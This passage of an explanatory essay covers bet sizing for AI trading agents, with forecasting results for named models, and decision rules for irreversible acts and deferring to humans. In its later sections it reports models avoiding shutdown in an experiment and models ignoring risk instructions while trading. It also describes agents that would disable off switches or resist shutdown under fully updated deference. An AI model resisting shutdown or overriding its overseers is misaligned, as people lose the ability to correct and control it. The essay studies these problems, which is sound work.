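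The full stake produces growth only if the true chance is above about 62.7%. This is close to the 62.5% threshold above which the agent's forecast has a better Brier score than the market's. The thresholds differ slightly because growth under Kelly betting depends on the logarithmic score rather than the Brier score.

Staking too much does more harm than staking too little. An agent whose belief is right keeps about three quarters of the growth it would get from the full Kelly stake if it stakes half that amount, but it loses money if it stakes twice the Kelly amount.

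### Fractional Kelly as deference

Many gamblers bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half, because the full amount makes them nervous. A line of algebra from Beygelzimer and colleagues shows why this amounts to deferring to the price. If the fraction is λ, then

λ(p − q) / (1 − q) = ([λp + (1 − λ)q] − q) / (1 − q)

The right-hand side is the full Kelly stake for someone who believes λp + (1 − λ)q, the linear pool of the agent's estimate and the price, with λ as the own weight. For example, if the agent's estimate is 70% and the price is 55%, one third of its Kelly stake equals the full stake for a belief of 0.70/3 + 0.55 × 2/3, or 60%. In both cases the agent spends $111 of its $1,000.

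The size of a bet therefore shows how much the bettor defers to the market. At a price of 55 cents, an agent that reports a probability of 70% but stakes only 11% of its wealth is betting as if the probability were 60%, unless it has another reason for caution. A user who sees only the order can infer the agent's belief in the same way, so a stake of 5% of wealth at that price implies a belief of 57.25%.

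The fraction can also reflect how much evidence the agent has relative to the market. If the agent's belief rests on t observations of a repeated event and the market's on t′ separate ones, Beygelzimer and colleagues' formula for the fraction is t/(t + t′). An agent that bets one third of Kelly therefore assumes that the traders have seen twice as many observations as it has. The fraction should be zero against perfectly rational traders, because their price would already reflect anything the agent knows.

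An agent can also let its results set the fraction of Kelly it bets. Suppose it divides its money equally between two accounts, one that bets full Kelly on the agent's independent estimates and one that accepts the price as correct and so never bets. The agent starts at half Kelly. If it wins its first bet at 55 cents, the betting account holds 56% of the money, so the fraction rises to 0.56. If it loses, the fraction falls to 0.40. The agent can never lose more than half its wealth this way, but that is still a lot to lose to learn that it has no edge. It could learn the same thing by keeping a record of its estimates without trading on them.

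### Whether to shrink again for uncertainty

An agent that has already lowered its estimate from 70% to 60% in response to the price should not also cut its stake to a third for the same reason. The full Kelly stake at 60% is 11% of wealth. A third of that is 3.7%, which is the full Kelly stake for an estimate of 56.7%. If 60% was the right final estimate, the second cut gives up nearly half of the possible growth.

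Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, nonetheless argue that bettors should reduce their stakes when they have only estimated the probability, because staking too much reduces growth more than staking too little by the same amount. Suppose the true chance is 70%, but the agent estimates 60% half the time and 80% the other half. Under the Kelly rule, it then stakes 11% or 56% of its wealth. Compared with the ideal stake, the low stake reduces growth by 2.2 percentage points and the high one by 2.8. The agent's growth averages 2.2% per bet, but reducing both stakes to about 69% of the Kelly amount raises it to 3.2%.

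Baker and McHale approximate the best fraction as

k = (p − q)² / [(p − q)² + σ²]

where p is the true chance and σ is the typical error in the estimate. Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, reproduced their model for a bet at even odds with a true chance of 70%. The best fraction was about half when the typical error was 20 percentage points, and nearly one when it was 5. Baker and McHale also found that the reduced stakes did better than ordinary Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data.

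The formula is hard to use because the agent does not know p. If it substitutes its own estimate, it keeps a larger share of its Kelly stake when the disagreement is larger. An agent with a typical error of 20 points that estimates 90% against a consensus of 55% would keep three quarters of its Kelly stake and bet 59% of its wealth. But a 35-point disagreement is more likely than a small one to come from a mistake, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

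A Bayesian can object that the probability already includes the uncertainty. For any fixed stake, expected growth is linear in p, so an agent that thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 60% or 80% has the same best stake as one that is certain of 70%. Morse had a related doubt about Baker and McHale's model, which seemed neither fully Bayesian nor fully frequentist.

The two sides are describing different kinds of estimate. Baker and McHale treat the estimate as a noisy measurement that scatters around the truth, which fairly describes an agent's independent estimate. The Bayesian argument applies to a final estimate that already accounts for the noise. An agent can check which kind it has by looking at past cases in which its final estimate was about 60% and the price was about 55 cents. If 60% of those events happened, uncertainty gives it no further reason to reduce the stake.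 If only 56% did, it should lower the estimate, which will also reduce the stake.

How much to shrink the stake also depends on which mistakes matter most. In *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, Chu, Wu and Swartz derive smaller stakes for sports bettors, who often overestimate their chance of winning, and find that the recommended stake varies markedly with how one measures the loss from an error.

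### Bets that win or lose together

The basic Kelly formula sizes each bet as if it were the only one. Suppose an agent finds three 55-cent contracts, believes each has a 70% chance of paying out, and stakes a third of its wealth on each. If all three depend on the same court ruling, a bad ruling leaves it with nothing.

If two contracts always pay out together, they are one bet, and the agent should stake one sixth of its wealth on each. If they are unrelated, the best stake is about 30% on each. Most pairs fall between these cases, and the agent will seldom know exactly where. An error in its own reasoning can also link contracts that have nothing else in common. For example, an agent that overestimates how often regulators approve products will make the same mistake on every contract that depends on an approval.

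Only one of several contracts on rival outcomes can win, so each bet partly insures the others. *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* (Whelan, 2023) analyzes a bettor who finds favorable odds on several possible winners of the same event. Because of this insurance, the best strategy is to stake more in total than separate Kelly calculations would give. It can include bets that lose money on average, because they pay out when the others fail.

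All of this assumes that the bettor's probabilities are right. When Whelan assumed instead that the bookmaker's odds were right and the bettor's beliefs wrong, the more sophisticated strategy lost more money than the simple one. An agent without a proven edge would do better to limit its total stake on everything that depends on the same event.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly rule for decades, including in a 1979 paper. He accepted that, given enough bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a substantially different strategy, but he denied that this makes the rule right for everyone.

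The Kelly rule maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, which treats every doubling as equally valuable, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. People who value money differently would be making a mistake, by their own standards, if they followed it. Someone who cared only about average dollars would stake everything on each 55-cent contract. If the true chance is 70%, ten such bets multiply her wealth by 11 on average, but she has a 97% chance of ending with nothing. Someone who fears losses more than the logarithm implies should stake less than Kelly.

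Whelan shows that a common rule for cautious bettors, dividing the Kelly stake by the bettor's degree of risk aversion, is often inaccurate. In the standard model, someone twice as risk-averse as a Kelly bettor should stake 17.4% of her wealth on the contract at 55 cents, close to the 16.7% that half Kelly gives. But if she thinks a 10-cent contract has a 20% chance of paying out, she should stake 4.8%, while half Kelly gives 5.6%.

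Samuelson also pointed out that a Kelly bettor can lose heavily however long she plays. Ziemba has long recommended the rule, but he agrees with this point in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). He describes 1,000 runs of a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each returning an average of $1.14 per dollar staked.

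| Result | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that ended with a profit | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The bettor knew the exact odds of every bet, so the $18 result came from bad luck alone. Half Kelly reduced the share of runs that ended without a profit from 13% to 4.6%, but it also cut median wealth by more than half.

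*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly strategy may need very many bets to outperform other strategies when the risks are high, though a moderate number can be enough when they are low. For the 55-cent contract, even if the chance of winning is exactly 70% every time, full Kelly needs about 420 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of half Kelly, which would take an agent about eight years at one bet a week.

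An AI agent that trades for a user has to apply the user's attitude to risk and know what she counts as her wealth, which the Kelly formula can't determine. Suppose a user with $100,000 in savings gives the agent $1,000, and the Kelly fraction for a contract is a third. The stake would be $333 if her wealth is the account, but $33,333 if it is her savings, so a strict calculation based on her savings would put the entire $1,000 into that contract. If she will never add more money, and losing the $1,000 would end the project, the agent should treat the account as her total wealth.

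### Turning accuracy into profit

Even a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money by sizing bets badly. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) looked for a staking rule that prevents this. Kagan works for Kalshi Research, part of the exchange where the researchers ran their live test, and Kalshi earns fees when people trade.

Their rule depends on how one scores accuracy. For the Brier score, the agent buys contracts in proportion to its disagreement with the price. Its expected profit then has three parts:

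expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much more accurate the agent is than the market. Divergence is how far the agent's forecast is from the price. Liquidity loss is the extra amount the agent pays because its own buying pushes the price up.

Suppose an agent that estimates a 70% chance follows this rule when the price is 55 cents, and buys 0.3 contracts, twice the disagreement. If the true chance is 60%, its expected Brier score is worse than the market's by 0.0075. Subtracting this from the divergence of 0.15², or 0.0225, gives an average profit of 1.5 cents before any liquidity loss. An agent can therefore make money while forecasting less accurately than the market, as long as the true chance is on the same side of the price as its estimate.

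The agent that staked a third of its wealth at the same price lost money, because Kelly growth equals the agent's logarithmic score minus the market's, with no bonus for diverging from the market. Making an average profit on fixed-size bets is therefore much easier than growing wealth with full Kelly stakes.

Gu and colleagues use a three-outcome example to show that Kelly can fail an accurate forecaster:

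| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Market price | 80¢ | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score than the market. A Kelly bettor divides her money according to her forecast, so she spends 64 cents of each dollar on A, 32 on B and 4 on C. She gets back 80 cents if A happens, $3.20 if B happens and 40 cents if C happens. On average she gets back 72 cents, a loss of 28%. The researchers' rule makes a profit here.

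But the example is less damaging to Kelly than it looks, because a Kelly bettor's growth depends on the logarithmic score, and the forecaster does much worse than the market on that score. She gave only 4% to the outcome that had an 80% chance. The example does show that an operator who tests an agent with the Brier score cannot assume that Kelly stakes are safe for it. The difference between the two scores matters most when an agent gives very low probabilities to things that happen.

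### What 94,453 forecasts showed

Gu and colleagues tested staking rules on 94,453 archived forecasts for Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. The forecasts came from 18 entries, some of which were the same model with different instructions. Five entries were more accurate than the market, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference above zero. The table gives their results and those of two less accurate entries. In the last two columns, each entry spends the same total, divided among contracts either in proportion to its disagreement with the price or equally.

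| Entry | Score gap | Return, stakes proportional to disagreement | Return, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (version B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (version A) | +0.0039 | +27.9% | +2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +25.9% | +5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (version B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% | +3.8% |
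| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −6.8% | −3.5% |

These results are some of the best signs so far that language models can forecast more accurately than market prices. The evidence is still limited. By a rough calculation, only the lead of Gemini's version A would remain statistically significant after correcting for the testing of 18 entries. The entries also forecast many of the same kinds of events, so one run of luck could have helped several of them. The simulation used real buying and selling prices but assumed that the agent's orders would not move them, which makes large bets in thin markets look more profitable than they would be.

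GPT-5.5 made money despite being less accurate than the market, as the profit formula allows. Its divergence from the market added 32.2 percentage points to its return, and its inaccuracy subtracted 15.4.

Simulated Kelly betting lost everything for many of the models, including Claude Fable 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 1,200%. But this was not a fair test of the Kelly rule. The appendix gives the stake as |p − q|/(1 − q) for every bet, but the correct divisor for a bet on "no" is q. The appendix also lets the agent borrow when the stake exceeds its wealth, which the Kelly rule never requires on a single contract. If a contract costs 95 cents (q = 0.95) and the agent believes the probability is 80% (p = 0.80), the appendix's formula stakes three times the agent's wealth, while the Kelly rule stakes 16% of it.

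The researchers also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours, the agent reviewed its markets and adjusted its positions. It finished with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so a handful of contracts produced much of the profit. The result supports Gu and colleagues' modest description of the trial as a test of whether their method works with real prices and fees, rather than proof that the agent can reliably make money.

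### The same forecasts under five policies

Staking in proportion to disagreement helped the better forecasters in that study, but it can be disastrous for a poor one. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed the archived decisions of a Polymarket trading agent under five policies, using the same forecasts each time. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

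| Policy | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looked underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same contracts and total, stakes proportional to disagreement | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 each, only if the disagreement exceeded 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 each, after the system's full set of risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same contracts, stakes based on a quarter of Kelly | 42 | +15.9% |

The second policy put the most money where the agent disagreed most with the market, and those forecasts were often its least accurate. The risk checks rejected trades for reasons such as old market data, low confidence and too much money on one event. The 16 rejected trades account for about two thirds of the first policy's loss.

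The profit in the last row is much weaker evidence. It was $131 on 42 trades, and the same trades lost money at $10 each, so a few large winning bets could explain it. The researchers, who call their results preliminary, valued some contracts at their current price because they had not yet paid out. The replay is good evidence for filtering trades, but it cannot show that a quarter of Kelly is the right stake for a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.329. An agent this inaccurate should first find out whether it has any edge.

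Wang and colleagues put their limits in ordinary code outside the language model, so the model cannot override them. They cite an earlier live test, Prediction Arena, in which six models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%. The models often did not follow written instructions about risk, and only the limits built into the software constrained them. A fixed cap, like the $100 per match in the World Cup study, keeps one bad estimate from emptying the account, but it is the same for strong and weak opportunities.

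### Does better information make an agent richer?

If two agents bet what they believe, Kelly's mathematics predicts that the better-informed agent's wealth will grow faster by exactly the difference in their information. Qian (2026) tested this with copies of Claude Opus 4.8 in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, and published the predictions and pass marks before running the experiment.

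The agents bet on three coin flips, which have eight possible outcomes. Each agent saw some of the flips, in some versions through a sensor that was occasionally wrong. All bets went into a pool, and the agents who had bet on the actual outcome divided it in proportion to their bets. Qian measured information, in nats, by how far an agent's stated probabilities moved from the starting ones. Learning the result of one fair coin flip provides 0.693 nats.

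For every pair of agents, the gap in wealth growth matched the gap in information to within 0.046 nats, just inside the pass mark of 0.05. The match would be exact for perfect Bayesians, so the experiment in effect tested how close the models' stated probabilities came to that ideal.

In a separate 40-round market, three agents watched the same coin through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. An agent with useful but inferior information can therefore lose nearly all its money to a better-informed one.

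One prediction, that agents with identical information would stay equally rich, failed in two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents often bet everything on some outcomes and nothing on others, so a single unlucky difference between two copies could permanently ruin one of them. A Kelly bettor avoids this by putting some money on every outcome she thinks possible. The experiment used one model in a very simple world, but it shows that even well-informed agents can ruin themselves if nobody limits their stakes.

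### Stakes other than money

An agent can also vary how much time, effort or exposure it commits to a view. The hospital's agent, for example, can ask a pharmacist to spend an afternoon reviewing the newer trials of drug B. If she finds the evidence strong, the hospital could seek approval for a small trial and enlarge it if the early results are good.

The Kelly formula can't be applied directly here, because there is no price and nobody knows the payoff, but the reasoning behind it still helps. The agent should commit more when its final estimate is further from the consensus and its record on similar questions is better. It should keep enough in reserve to try again after a failure. If several projects depend on the same doubtful assumption, it should set one budget for all of them.

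An agent that loses a third of its wealth has less to bet next time, but one that wastes an afternoon may still get a full budget of hours the next week. The case for very small stakes is therefore weaker when the agent risks only time from a budget that renews every week, and stronger when it risks something hard to rebuild, such as a user's trust.

A trial can also be worth running when the agent expects it to fail, because the result may improve many later decisions. The Kelly formula leaves out this benefit. If a new supplier costs the same as the current one, has only a 30% chance of being better, and the possible gain and loss are equal, the formula gives a stake of zero. But a company that places one order in fifty with the new supplier risks little and may find a better source for the next ten years. This works only when the agent can make a small commitment, which some choices don't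 allow.

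## Actions that cannot be scaled down or undone

An agent that is unsure about a contract can buy ten instead of a thousand. It can't scale down a public accusation in the same way, and a later retraction won't reach everyone who read the accusation. For acts like this, the agent has to work out how sure it must be before acting at all.

### A threshold for acting

Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an act brings a gain G if the agent's belief is right and a loss L if it is wrong. At a probability p the act is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

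p > L / (L + G)

The threshold for buying the 55-cent contract is its price, or 55%, so an agent with a 70% belief passes it. But if a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, the threshold for publishing is 90%. Publishing on a 70% belief then does more harm than good on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2).

The formula uses the agent's final probability estimate, and a high threshold leaves little room for error in it. If events that the agent puts at 95% happen only 88% of the time, the agent will act on them under a 90% threshold and lose on average. Detecting that gap takes about 80 resolved cases. The loss is also an estimate, and if it is thirty times the gain instead of nine, the threshold rises from 90% to 97%.

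### Waiting for more information

Suppose a company's agent is deciding whether to delete an old database. It thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody needs the data, in which case deletion saves $10,000. If somebody does need it, the company loses $30,000. Deletion therefore gains an average of 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $30,000 = $2,000. The formula favors deletion because 80% is above the 75% threshold.

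But the formula compares deleting now only with never deleting. If an audit next month will show for certain whether anyone needs the data, the agent can wait and delete only if nobody does. Deleting now would make the audit useless. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 before subtracting any loss from the month's delay, so it is better unless that loss is more than 6.

The audit is valuable because it might change the decision, so waiting for it would gain nothing if every possible finding would leave the agent above 75%. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the decision-maker maximizes expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that an agent built to pay special attention to the worst case may not meet these conditions and can refuse free information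 because it might be misleading. A designer who wants a cautious agent should therefore check that it will still accept free information.

Sometimes the agent can make the act reversible instead. If it keeps a backup, and the burden of restoring the data would be only 1, deletion is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, minus the burden of keeping the backup. That is nearly as good as waiting for the audit.

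### The off-switch game

The agent could also ask a manager. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent that wants to help a person gains by letting her stop it. Their game has a robot and a human, and goes as follows:

1. The robot is considering an act but is unsure how much it would help or harm the human. It can act without permission, propose the act and wait, or switch itself off.
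2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, whoever does it.
3. The human knows what the act is worth to her. If she is rational, she allows it when the value is at least zero.
4. The robot wants what is best for her, so it chooses its first move by considering what her answer would tell it.

If the manager always knows whether anyone needs the database, she approves deletion in the 80% of cases where it helps and blocks it in the rest. Asking her is worth 8, compared with 2 for deleting without permission. The difference is the expected harm she prevents, 0.2 × 30 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a rational person is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the act could either help or harm.

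The result depends on her answer being evidence about the act. If lightning triggered the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

If the manager gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.6. At an error rate e, it is worth 8 − 14e, which falls to 2, the value of deleting without asking, when e is about 43%. A "no" then lowers the agent's probability that deleting is right only to 75%, the threshold for deleting, so her refusal no longer gives it a reason to stop.

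The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the judge has to be:

| Agent's probability that the act is good | Acting without asking | Asking a perfect judge | Asking a judge who errs 10% of the time | Asking stops paying above this error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2 | 7 | 5.4 | 44% |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 3% |

(At 70%, the agent's alternative to asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0.)

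Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Asking also takes the manager's time. At 80%, with a manager who errs 10% of the time, the agent should ask only if the loss to her from answering is less than 4.6. At 99%, asking even a manager who never errs adds only 0.3. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that asks before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate, which would be safe but practically useless. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it.

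An agent that asks too often may also make its manager a worse judge. If she gets fifty requests a day and starts approving them all without reading them, the value of asking returns to 2, minus her time.

### Telling the person what the agent knows

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an agent has code for deleting some files. The code works on only one version of the user's operating system, either the old or the new. The user knows which version she has, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

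| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks "May I run it?" without saying what the code is for, the user should agree only if she has the new version, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs old-version code without asking, where the worst result is −1, and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Always asking is therefore not the best policy here, even though the user is perfectly rational and the agent has the same goals.

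But if the agent tells her which version the code is for, she can approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. The agent that wants to delete the database should therefore include in its request to the manager the date someone last used it and a list of the programs that connect to it. Telling her only part of what it knows is less dependable, because when communication is limited, the best policy can involve asking less often.

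### Agents that see no reason to ask

An agent that is certain an act is good expects to gain nothing by asking a human first. If it is sure that deletion is worth 10, it expects 10 from asking someone who never errs, and 9 from asking someone who wrongly refuses 10% of the time. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), such an agent treats human intervention as interference that carries no useful information.

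Designers could try to prevent this by making the agent uncertain about what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the uncertainty may not last. Once the agent has learned all it can from watching people, it will have no more reason to defer and will act on its conclusions, even if they are wrong. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown so that it can finish learning and act later. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as his institute's reply to the Berkeley group behind the off-switch game.

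Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only through the off switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the database example, logs that settled the question for certain would be worth 8 to the agent, more than the 6.6 it gets from a manager who errs 10% of the time.

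An agent that decides alone does no harm if it has learned correctly, but it is dangerous if it is confident and wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines that designers have a one in ten chance of making a sign error, so that the agent counts a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty agent causes this loss half the time, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all agents. Nobody can gain more than 2 from the agent, so building it does more harm than good on average, whatever orders the human gives. An off switch does not help if the agent can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty agent always calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping.

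An agent's model of its user can also leave out something she cares about. Suppose an agent chooses flights by price and duration, and its user keeps picking expensive ones because she avoids a certain airport. The agent may conclude that she is careless and start overruling her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Agents whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than agents that followed every order. Agents whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than those that followed every order.

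### How much of the result survives

Milli and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, an agent with an accurate model of their wishes can do better than one that follows every order. They still recommend that the agent lean toward obedience and test its model before departing from orders. The agent follows its first ten orders while checking whether each one fits its model. If the orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. Carey replies that some faulty agents would pass this test. An agent that cannot tell a good action from a bad one would judge that it had predicted the human's choices perfectly, then choose the bad action every time.

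Freedman and Gleave found that small changes to the game could break the result and that others could restore it. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the human responds to the first proposal by telling the robot to switch off. The robot learns that the proposed act is bad, but it stays on because it could propose something better in the remaining 99 rounds. The result returns if the human can also say "wait", because the robot can then infer from "switch off" that she has nothing better for it to do. A user interface can offer the same choice with separate buttons for "not this" and "stop working". Freedman and Gleave also note that the agents that failed their test usually paused or looked for more information rather than carrying out the rejected plan, which might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

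Neth is less reassured, because a single failure can do serious harm when the act is permanent. He uses Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange forever. If the robot is confident in the plan and thinks people sometimes misreport their wishes, it may go ahead without asking. Neth adds that an agent may be glad to hear a person's answer and still not defer to it.

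In the database case, the agent uses its own probability to decide whether to ask, so overconfidence makes it less likely to seek a check when it most needs one. Suppose it is 99% sure that nobody needs the data, but deletions that it rates at 99% are harmless only 80% of the time. It calculates that asking a manager who errs 10% of the time is worth 8.9 and acting alone is worth 9.6, so it doesn't ask. At the true rate of 80%, asking is worth 6.6 and acting alone is worth 2.

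That is a good reason to always require permission for irreversible acts, rather than let the agent decide case by case whether it needs permission. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the agent's model were wrong. In his example, forcing the agent to stop on command turns the losing bet into one worth 0.9. The benefit disappears if the agent can bypass the module, so the module has to cover every route to the act.

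Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the technical safeguards researchers have proposed would considerably reduce performance, and that existing arguments do not establish that agents about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. He reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models partway through a series of math problems that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained exactly how to comply, none of the three models they tested resisted. These models are now old and nothing serious was at stake, but the results are a good reason to tell an agent precisely what "stop" requires it to do.

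### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. This is true even if all the members want what is best for everyone.

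In their model, each agent's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If the act is worth −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With N independent agents, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four agents, 58% for five and 82% for ten.

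When an action cannot be scaled down or undone, the group member with the highest estimate of its value decides whether it happens. That estimate is likely to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse, which gets worse as the group grows. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that the other participants may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item. An agent that finds itself alone in favor of an act should likewise count everyone who could have done it and chose not to.

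### Copies of one model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes when given the same evidence, which changes the risk. The table uses five agents and the act worth −1. Its middle row uses an error correlation of 0.77, the average that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found among models from different companies.

| Agents' errors | At least one favors the act | A majority favors it | All five favor it |
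|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.77 | 32% | 14% | 5% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |

If one agent can do all the damage, for example by publishing a secret, five identical copies are safer than five independent agents, because the copies are no more likely to act than one agent is.

The comparison reverses if the harm grows with the number of agents acting. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have an agent that can switch patients from drug A to drug B. If the agents err independently, about 160 hospitals switch wrongly, and doctors can compare results there with results at the other 840. If the agents are identical, there is an 84% chance that none switches and a 16% chance that all switch at once. The average number of wrong switches is the same, but if all the hospitals switch, drug B might run out, and no hospital would still be using drug A for comparison.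 Staggering the change over several months would give people time to notice a mistake.

A majority vote among identical copies gives no protection, because it is wrong exactly as often as one agent is.

### Comparing the remedies

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, compares several rules a group could use to avoid acting too often. Its model can also be used to calculate how five independent agents would do under each rule, for a harmful act worth −1 and for a good one worth +1.

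| Rule | Harmful act happens | Good act happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All share their evidence and act on the average | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Sharing evidence works best, but it takes time and the agents may not know who else could act. Sometimes sharing is itself the dangerous act, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a method for making a virus more contagious.

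An agent can raise its own threshold for acting without communicating with the others. It asks what the act would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if true values vary as much as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents, 1 for four, and somewhat higher for five. The agent has to guess how many others could act and how independent they are, because a threshold meant for a thousand independent agents would be far too strict for a thousand copies of the same agent.

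The other rules let agents keep their beliefs while giving up the decision. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group can defer to a law, hold a vote or let one member decide, even if that member is chosen by an arbitrary trait such as height. If a vote is impossible, each agent can imagine how the others would vote and act accordingly. An AI agent that does this should be careful not to assume that the others think as it does.

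These rules also need a fair way to choose who decides. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, and the public, which had the most to gain, would have had no vote. A vote among a company's agents about whether to report the company would have the same flaw.

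### When blocking and silence do the harm

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without wider agreement. Bostrom and colleagues concede that some historical cases are awkward for their principle, which seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential that overconfident dissenters brought them closer to the right balance. Discouraging dissent could make things worse where people still defer too much. This also applies to language models, some of which almost always follow other agents' conclusions.

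An agent can also do harm alone by refusing to act. If an act needs the consent of all five agents, one worth +1 fails 58% of the time, because one pessimist can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto held by each permanent member of the UN Security Council as an example. A company creates the same problem if a safety warning has to pass through five AI agents and any of them can decide not to forward it. Letting any one of them send the warning to a person would mean more false alarms but fewer missed dangers.

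An agent usually needs much less confidence to speak than to act. Suppose the hospital's agent tells a pharmacist that drug B may be better for patients over eighty. If it is wrong, she wastes an afternoon, which counts as a loss of 1. If it is right, the patients might gain 30. The agent should therefore tell her if its confidence is above 1/31, or about 3%, and it is 70% confident. If switching the drug would require 90%, the agent should leave the prescription alone and show her the trials today.

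## Rules for deferring and dissenting

Several companies have published documents describing how they want their AI models to behave. Most want a model to state its disagreement and leave the decision to the person responsible, roughly as the hospital's agent should. But their reasons differ, and those reasons matter if an agent turns out to be more accurate than the people it works for.

### What developers ask of their models

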